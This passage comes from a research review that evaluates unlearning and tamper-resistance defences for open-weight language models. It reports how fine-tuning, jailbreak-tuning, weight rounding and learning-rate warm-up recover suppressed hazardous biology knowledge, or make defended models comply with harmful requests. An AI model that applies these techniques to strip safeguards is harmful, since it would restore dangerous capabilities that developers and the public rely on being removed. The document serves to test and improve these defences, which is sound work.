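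| Changes to the input vectors or activations | 2 | The weights | Success tended to rise and fall with that of the text attacks |
| Removal of the least important weights | 1 | The weights | Also tracked the text attacks |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 1 | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Also tracked the text attacks |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers, through a small set of added weights or all the weights | 2 | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Raised accuracy by more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful |

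### Low scores and what came back

To choose the best version from each method, Che and colleagues calculated an *unlearning score*:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in utility) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

Utility is a weighted average of three tests. Two sets of exam questions, MMLU and AGIEval, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades longer answers and therefore detects a loss of fluency, counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model guesses at random on hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. The original model scores 0.

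Rerouting, for example, lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy almost as far, to 0.28, but it also lowered utility to 0.27, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or 0.09.

The table shows the version of each method with the highest unlearning score. The second and third columns give WMDP accuracy after the most effective attack of each kind.

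| Method | WMDP accuracy before attack | After added text | After changes to weights or activations | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
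| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The strongest attack restored 91% of the accuracy that rerouting had removed, all of what ELM had removed and 70% of what RMU had removed, even though rerouting and ELM look almost perfect on the usual tests. The unlearning score is therefore a poor guide for a developer who plans to publish the weights.

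A researcher who tested rerouting only with added text would have seen accuracy rise from 0.26 to 0.28 and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Which community a method came from mattered little, since methods from unlearning, concept erasure and representation engineering all failed in much the same way.

The comparison also casts doubt on latent adversarial training. Its creators found that adding it to RMU made the knowledge harder to retrain. Here, the combination ended at 0.64, whereas RMU alone ended at 0.57. This suggests that the benefit doesn't carry over reliably, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a different model and attack.

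### Recovery within 16 steps

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can reliably reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, though their list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the figure may not cover every test. A single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless papers can't have taught the models that much about dangerous pathogens, so these six methods had only suppressed the knowledge.

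Slower recovery in some tests may only reflect the attacker's settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained several well-known unlearned models on hazardous biology. Some took longer to recover, but only when each training step was small. None of the methods prevented recovery when the researchers tried a wide enough range of step sizes.

TAR was the exception in Che and colleagues' experiments, as only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. They consider this unremarkable because the model could hardly write fluent text. But gradient difference left the model just as incoherent, and fine-tuning still brought its accuracy back to 0.67, so incoherence can't be the whole explanation. TAR probably did make retraining harder, but it damaged the model more than any developer would accept.

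### Three components behind eleven tests

If the 11 tests all exploit the same weakness, running all of them wastes effort. To check, Che and colleagues recorded how much each test raised the accuracy of each of the 65 models. They gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, then used *principal component analysis*, which finds a few combined scores that capture most of the variation in a table. Three combined scores captured 89% of the variation. If the 11 tests were unrelated and equally variable, three would capture about 27%.

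The main contrast was between fine-tuning on biology papers and everything else. Correlations among the text attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 tests were nearly repeats, which makes the 89% less surprising. The 65 models weren't independent either, as most were successive versions from eight training runs. Still, the result is a good reason to choose a few tests of different kinds instead of many similar ones.

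Developers of hosted models, whose users can't change the weights, could also use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract. The more successful of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own text attack, which most of the team knew nothing about, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of them.

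The estimate depends on the subject matter, though. The Institute also gave the models a different biology test. Most of the recovery tests on WMDP were little help in predicting scores on that test once the models' ordinary WMDP scores were taken into account.

Che and colleagues ran the same 11 tests on nine published variants of Llama 3. Eight had refusal training or a related defence, and the ninth would comply with any request. All eight defended models were vulnerable, especially to fine-tuning. Three components explained 96% of the variation in the results, but that means much less with only nine models.

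### TamperBench and the search for the worst case

An attack may fail only because it used the wrong settings, so in *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the settings that did the most damage. They cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that independent testers broke the best defences within several hundred steps.

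They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five variants of Llama 3 with added defences. Each model faced nine tests, and each test had 40 attempts to find the best settings. All nine assume that the attacker has the weights:

- Six fine-tune the model on harmful material, some of it in other languages or in formats that work as jailbreaks.
- Two fine-tune it on harmless material, as an ordinary customer might.
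- One changes the input vectors while the model runs.

The outcome measure was the StrongREJECT score, where 1 is the most harmful. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search could produce models that complied with every request but had little knowledge left. One such model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

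All 21 models scored above 0.74 in the worst case. The most harmful attack for 14 of them was *jailbreak-tuning*, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Even harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

In a smaller set of experiments, larger models were no safer. After harmful fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, while the version with 8 billion scored 0.83. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model refused less often, because StrongREJECT scores also rise with the quality of the answers.

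Among the defended models, TAR again resisted tampering best but again lost general capability. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18 instead of 0.45. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues used weights published by TAR's creators, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the loss.

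A defence can also pass its own tests and fail a stronger one. Booster is meant to weaken the effect of harmful fine-tuning. With its settings tuned against a mild attack, in which 2% of the training data was harmful, it lowered the score of one 8-billion-weight Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. When the attacker used only harmful data and trained for longer, the score was at least 0.82. The first result might reassure a company that screens its customers' fine-tuning data, but it should give little reassurance to anyone publishing a model.

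TamperBench measures a model's willingness to help and doesn't test whether a method has removed knowledge, so its results complement Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

### Twelve methods, with answers in the model's own words

A model can fail a multiple-choice question because it has lost the knowledge or because it has lost the ability to answer anything. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a study first released in October 2025, tried to separate these cases by also asking for answers in the model's own words. They compared 12 methods on the same version of Llama 3 that Che and colleagues used, and sorted them into three families:

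- **Divergence-driven** methods push the model's predictions away from the original ones. They include gradient difference, NPO and several variants of NPO.
- **Representation misalignment** changes the activations, and covers RMU, rerouting, RMU with latent adversarial training, and TAR.
- **Rejection-based** methods train the model towards a refusal or a show of ignorance. Fan and colleagues put DPO, ELM and a method for teaching "I don't know" in this group.

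A separate language model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model succeeded on 70% of the questions, ELM on 38%, DPO on 24%, rerouting on 18%, RMU on 16% and NPO on 2%. ELM's result contrasts with Che and colleagues' tests, where it scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The two teams trained their own versions, so different settings may explain part of the gap.

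NPO had the lowest score, 2%, but its answers were often nonsense. When asked about a risk of making RNA viruses, the model repeated the string "@nate". Such a model would fail questions on any subject, so its low score is weak evidence that it has lost hazardous knowledge in particular.

A second comparison, on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, shows how easily multiple-choice tests can miss this damage. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and a lower score is better on hazardous biology.

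| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hazardous biology, own words | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| School mathematics, own words | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Following instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Hazardous biology after training on hazardous text | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Hazardous biology after training on school mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |

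Judging by their MMLU scores, the two models are about equally useful, but the NPO model couldn't solve a single mathematics problem. Training it on mathematics raised its hazardous biology score to 0.60. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so the training must have repaired the model's ability to use what it already knew. This weakens Łucki and colleagues' suggestion that NPO unlearns more deeply.

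The RMU model, by contrast, didn't recover after training on mathematics. This seems to conflict with Łucki and colleagues' finding that 10 unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. Recovery may depend on the unrelated text, the model or the strength of the original unlearning. Neither study alone is enough to conclude whether RMU survives ordinary fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues found that a method's resistance to jailbreaks predicted its resistance to retraining on hazardous text better than it predicted its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Training designed to make models resist tampering helped in most cases. RMU with latent adversarial training was again the exception, which adds to the doubts raised by Che and colleagues' results.

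Fan and colleagues' tests of rounding the weights show that even on a shared benchmark, the interpretation of a score depends on what it is compared with. Rounding raised NPO's score on MUSE questions about the deleted Harry Potter books from 2.1 to 30.3, which they count as failed forgetting. But in the original MUSE experiments, a model retrained without the books scored 28.9, so someone interested only in data deletion could see 30.3 as nearly ideal and 2.1 as a mistake. On WMDP, rounding left NPO's score at 0.28.

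A single average can also hide which parts of a subject remain after unlearning. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, tested eight unlearning methods on about 34,000 questions covering 13 areas of cyberattack knowledge. One version of gradient ascent removed some areas much more thoroughly than others, while a version of NPO removed them more evenly. Overall accuracy still correlated at 0.93 with their more detailed measure. The average is therefore good enough for ranking methods, but a developer who needs to know whether a particular skill remains has to test for that skill.

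### Harmless uses of the same knowledge

Developers often want a model to stop helping with fraud but still explain how to recognise it. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples around 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). They taught models both kinds of answer, used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful ones, and measured

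separation = helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions

Kale and Harris also trained one model on only the harmless answers and another on the harmless answers plus refusals of the harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. RMU had the highest separation of the four unlearning methods.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
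|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| The same model after RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Refusal training beat every unlearning method on separation, though it made the model slightly less helpful than RMU did. On a smaller Qwen model, refusal training scored 0.34 and the best unlearning method scored 0.26. The harmless questions are necessary because a test with only harmful ones would have ranked gradient ascent first. On the Qwen model, gradient ascent reduced harmfulness to 0.07, the lowest figure of all, but it also reduced helpfulness to 0.08.

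The comparison favours refusal training, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. The refusal-trained model was trained on example refusals that the unlearning methods didn't have, and the test questions closely resembled its training data. It also had an easier task, because Kale and Harris started from the original model, which had never been trained on their harmful answers, while the unlearning methods started from a model that had just learned them. A fairer test would start refusal training from that same model.

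ConceptGuard doesn't include recovery tests, so it can't show whether any of these models lost the harmful knowledge. It also excludes the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism. For the harms it covers, a company that hosts its own model may care more about separation than removal, and these results give such a company little reason to prefer unlearning.

### Methods and models that the tests left out

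Neither Che and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues included model editing methods in their comparisons. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) compares ROME and MEMIT with gradient ascent, and Li, Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in their tests of editing, but nobody has run all 11 of Che and colleagues' recovery tests on an editing method. Editing methods need a list of facts, so researchers could more easily compare editing and unlearning methods on a few hundred known facts than on WMDP. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still said that nobody had thoroughly compared methods for tamper-resistant unlearning.

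The range of models is also narrow. Che and colleagues used one model from 2024, and most of Fan and colleagues' results come from the same model. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 70 billion weights and was used only in a short test of refusals. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a more capable model would rebuild the missing knowledge.

Most of the recovery tests also lack a comparison model that never learned the target, so they can't show how much of TAR's resistance comes from missing knowledge and how much from obstructed training. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could provide this comparison for biology if researchers applied the same removal methods to the unfiltered version, then ran the same tests on it and the filtered models.

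## Whether shared benchmarks would improve the conclusions

Che and colleagues ran the same tests on eight methods, which let them show that methods from different communities fail in much the same way. A shared benchmark, meaning a fixed set of data, tests and scoring rules that everyone uses, would allow such comparisons for every new method. Other fields have gained a great deal from shared benchmarks.

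In the 1960s the American engineer J. R. Pierce concluded that machine translation researchers were relying on attractive theories instead of results, and US funding for the field almost disappeared for decades. When the defence research agency DARPA returned to the field in the late 1980s, it gave competing teams the same data, and a referee scored their systems on unseen examples. The linguist Mark Liberman calls this the *common task framework*. He observed that error rates in such contests fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off.

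Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of recent progress in machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public challenges with an agreed numerical score. He writes that progress seems notably slower in fields that have adopted only two. The evidence is historical, and computing power grew enormously over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the practices themselves.

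They also require a task with an agreed right answer. People who build speech recognisers agree on what a recording says, but the five communities disagree about what a model should say when someone asks where the invented novelist was born. For a shared benchmark to improve their conclusions, four things would have to be true:

- Researchers can't compare the results they have now.
- The communities' targets are similar enough for one test.
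- A good score predicts what will happen when people use or attack the model.
- The test still works after researchers have designed methods to do well on it.

### Results that researchers cannot compare

Fan and colleagues listed the benchmarks used to test 12 unlearning methods. Gradient difference had results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful questions and answers, NPO on TOFU, and rerouting only on its creators' own tests. Five of the 12 had no results on WMDP, and only five had been through a recovery test that changed the weights. Hossain and colleagues made a similar chart of four defences against tampering and three safety tests, and no two defences had been evaluated on the same test.

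Even the units differ. Hossain and colleagues cite a gap between thousands of steps in papers on defences and several hundred in outside tests. Their source, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gives the first figure in examples, not steps. A training step normally uses many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 313 steps, so the two figures could describe the same resistance.

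Some defences do prove weaker when retested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR, which the original paper claimed could resist as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In that paper, two fine-tuning attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely, and a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so the TAR paper had reported them correctly but had not repeated the attacks often enough.

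The original tests of representation noising had a similar problem. Their code kept the training examples in a fixed order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and again ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack.

They also worked out why TAR sometimes resisted. The first few training steps changed the weights so much that the model probably broke before it could relearn anything. An attacker could avoid this by increasing the step size gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and reducing it later.

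TAR's main results were averages over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, largely broke the defence, but only two of the attacks used it. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%. That would look like success, although an attacker needs only one method that works.

A shared protocol with several random seeds, tuned attacks and a rule that the worst result counts would probably have exposed these weaknesses earlier. But a shared protocol can also spread mistakes. If every group had used the code that kept the examples in a fixed order, they would all have gotten the same misleading numbers, and the agreement between their papers would have made the numbers more convincing.

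### Different targets on the same questions

Yoon and colleagues audited four leading benchmarks to see what each measures. Three of them appeared earlier. The fourth, RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), uses 13,131 questions to test whether a model has forgotten 200 famous people.

| Benchmark | Retrained reference | What a good forgetting score shows |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes | The model's answer probabilities resemble those of a model that never saw the authors |
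| MUSE | Yes, but only the privacy test compares models with it directly | Membership inference finds little trace; in the other forgetting tests, the model doesn't reproduce the text or the answers |
| RWKU | No | The model doesn't reveal the facts, even under hostile questioning |
| WMDP | No | The model answers fewer hazardous questions correctly |

Only TOFU and part of MUSE test whether a model resembles one that never had the data. Yoon and colleagues also cite two papers that used TOFU without its retrained reference model and counted a failure to reproduce the answers as forgetting. Two papers are too few to show how common this is, but they are another example of researchers using the same benchmark with different standards.

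The choice of forget set also favours one task over another. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a *memorisation score*, which for a single training example is

memorisation = probability of a right answer with the example in training − probability without it

For the novelist's 3 withdrawn documents together, the score for the question about her birthplace is 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01. The question is almost useless for testing deletion, because a method that changed nothing would be within one percentage point of perfect. The same 3 documents are a demanding test of capability unlearning, because the reference rate is only 2%.

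Researchers also disagree, with sound arguments on both sides, about where the target knowledge should come from. TOFU and MUSE first add it to the model by fine-tuning, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone substantially weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. They preferred WMDP, which tests knowledge that models already have. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, recommend fine-tuned targets because training a reference model is then practical.

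The communities can share questions, models and code, but not a definition of a good score. A benchmark that gave higher scores for answering "Trieste" less often would penalise a perfect deletion and give full marks to a model that declined to answer.

### Small changes that reverse a verdict

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on a public list of unlearning research. In 82% of them, the evaluation used separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Real users don't separate the two and might ask, for example, which of two writers was born first when the model is supposed to have forgotten only one.

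To imitate this, Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an author to forget and the second about an author to keep. A retrained model gave a vague, made-up answer to the first, without naming anyone, and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replied, "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise questions about the forget set and then corrupts them, answered both questions correctly, including the one whose answer it was meant to hide.

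Over the whole test, both of these methods did well on questions about the authors the model was supposed to remember when the questions were asked separately. They did much worse when the questions were asked in pairs, usually because the model declined the whole prompt. Gradient ascent scored lower on the separate questions, but pairing them hardly changed its score.

One test using WMDP replaced a wrong answer in each of the ordinary MMLU questions that check whether the model is still useful. The replacement was "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material used for unlearning. The original model's accuracy generally rose, perhaps because it could easily rule out the virus. After RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points, to near the level of guessing. RMU with latent adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category. Both methods had seemed to preserve general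 knowledge almost completely.

The tests assumed a well-meaning user who asks ordinary questions in English, so any method for a public chatbot should at least pass them. However, the evidence covers only a few methods, and a method that fails on paired questions could still be useful where a company can separate the questions first.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems with TAR. Its first published version scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard format, but over 45% when they put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this, but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Compared with the original model, its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, which suggests moderate damage, but its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%.

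It is even less clear whether WMDP scores predict how much help a criminal would get. A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject can search the web and summarise what it finds. Removing knowledge might make a model worse at this, since human experts search their own subjects better than novices do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

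Some scores do have predictive value. In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate of what text attacks could extract from nearly every model. This result supports building a benchmark around recovery tests, but it gives little reason to trust a benchmark in which researchers only question the model.

### Methods designed for the test

Every question in TOFU has an author's full name in either the question or the answer. Thaker and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that looks for the names of the authors to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." It blocked every question about these authors when they made up 1% or 5% of the total, and 99.7% when they made up 10%, missing only an answer that gave just a surname. It never blocked a question about anyone else.

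The filter leaves the weights unchanged. It would fail TOFU's own comparison with a retrained model, because the retrained model makes up answers where the filter declines to answer, but it would get a nearly perfect score in papers that omit this comparison. A filter may be a good product for a company that hosts its model, but its score provides no evidence about unlearning.

ECO's early results on WMDP were flawed because its classifier was trained on the test questions instead of the forget set that WMDP supplies. The testing software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the subjects of the harmless questions often included the word "college". The classifier apparently learned to rely on this word. It separated hazardous questions from harmless ones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, when Thaker and colleagues removed the line.

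They then trained their own simple classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Blocking the questions it flagged reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's published 31.2%. WMDP's main score therefore can't show whether a model has been changed or just placed behind a filter.

Hidden test questions, like those in DARPA's contests, would deal with much of this. Thaker and colleagues recommend questions in formats that developers haven't seen. But attackers can study a new removal method and look for its weak point. Speech recognition doesn't have this difficulty, because recordings don't change when recognisers improve. Qi and colleagues point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. After ten years of this research, testers still regularly broke defences published at leading conferences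 by slightly adapting known attacks.

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks would have the same problem. Its organisers could keep adding attacks, including some designed for each new method, but old scores would then not be comparable with new ones. They would have to retest the old methods or publish each score with its date.

### One protocol with several targets

The evidence supports sharing a procedure more than sharing a score. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean the safe is unbreakable.

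For a model, the equivalent would be a protocol in which researchers declare the following before they run any tests:

- **Target.** This could be the influence of certain documents, a whole subject or a kind of answer.
- **Reference.** Yoon and colleagues ask for a retrained model or, where that is too expensive, a stated substitute such as a version saved before the model saw the data.
- **Access.** Thaker and colleagues suggest stating whether the adversary can download the weights, fine-tune the model, see its probabilities or compare it with an earlier version.
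- **Effort.** A limit on examples, steps and attempts makes results comparable.

The results would then form a grid. The one below is for the novelist, and all its figures are invented, including the rates for Trieste carried over from earlier in the example. Each figure shows how often a model gives the stated kind of answer, and a method does well when its figure is close to the reference model's. In the row for access to the weights, the tester first fine-tunes every model, including the reference, on facts about the novelist other than her birthplace.

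| Target and measure | Access | Reference | Unchanged model | Refusal training | Capability unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 3 documents: names Trieste | Prompts | 95% | 96% | 0% | 12% |
| Delete the 3 documents: describes the burned novel | Prompts | 1% | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Remove the novelist: names Trieste | Prompts | 2% | 96% | 0% | 12% |
| Remove the novelist: names Trieste | Weights | 5% | 97% | 92% | 30% |
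| Follow a policy: declines to discuss her | Prompts | 100% | 3% | 99% | 10% |

Which method comes closer to the reference depends on the adversary's access, even when the target (everything about the novelist) and the question stay the same. If users can only write prompts, the model names Trieste 0% of the time after refusal training and 2% after capability unlearning, so refusal training is closer. If the adversary has the weights, the rates are 92% and 30%, so capability unlearning is closer.

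When the target is only the 3 documents, both methods are far from the reference on Trieste, while the unchanged model almost matches it. A protocol therefore also needs the question about the burned novel, where the unchanged model is 39 points from the reference.

Combining the rows into one score would make the ranking depend on which rows the organisers had chosen. Averaged over all five rows, refusal training is 37 points from the reference and capability unlearning is 42, so refusal training ranks higher. Without the policy row, the averages are 46 and 30, and the order reverses.

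The protocol also needs sensible pass marks. Yang and Yeung had found that fixed marks rejected almost all of their retrained references, so they set new ones using the references' results and the variation between independent retrainings. The new procedure approved an unlearned version in 15 of their 45 cases and none in the rest. The approved versions gave reworded facts a probability within a factor of about 2 of the reference's, whereas versions chosen by similarity on the training wordings differed from it by a factor of about 176. This comparison favours the new procedure, which selected versions partly by the same measure. Still, the protocol should require the retrained reference to pass every test that a method must pass, and it should allow "uncertified" as a result.

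With a shared benchmark, researchers could still report only the cells in which their method does well, just as they can now choose a benchmark that favors it. The empty cells would at least be visible, but reviewers would have to ask about them, and no protocol can ensure that they do.

The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. Hossain and colleagues needed 7,560 attack runs for one kind of target. Each reference model adds a training run, and a careful comparison needs several. University groups could do this for small models or fine-tuned facts, but these cases least resemble the large models that developers worry about.

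Thaker and colleagues also doubt that testing can ever be enough, and want more work on methods with proofs. This is good advice for data deletion, where sharded training shows that guarantees are possible, though with trade-offs. It is less useful to a developer worried about virology, because nobody has yet proved that a method removes a whole subject from a large language model. That developer can use a benchmark to show that a method fails, and can place some limited trust in a method that withstands many different attacks.

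### How much of the grid exists

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) comes closest to the shared infrastructure that Donoho describes. It combines widely used benchmarks, methods and measures in one codebase, compares eight unlearning methods on ten measures, and publishes the resulting models. It also tests the measures themselves, which few benchmarks do. But according to Fan and colleagues, it focuses mainly on TOFU, so most of its results concern deleting data about fictional authors.

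More recent work covers other parts of the grid. Hossain and colleagues test refusals against attackers who have the weights, and their software could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge. Fan and colleagues test hazardous knowledge with both prompts and weight changes, but have no reference model that never learned it. Yang and Yeung have a reference for every case, but use small models and invented facts.

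None of these projects tests the same methods against several targets, each with its own reference and levels of access. Readers can't combine the results into one grid either, because the projects use different models and mostly different methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also notes that researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning attacks and paid less attention to merging models or training a new model on an old one's answers. Developers have been slow to publish such tests, and the paper identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing hostile fine-tuning before release.

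A first step would be to take the models that *OpenUnlearning* has already published, fine-tune them on facts about some of the forgotten authors, and test them on the others. Doing the same to TOFU's retrained reference model would show how much of any recovery comes from the fine-tuning. This would add a test that uses access to the weights to a benchmark that already has a reference model, and it would require fine-tuning only a few small models.
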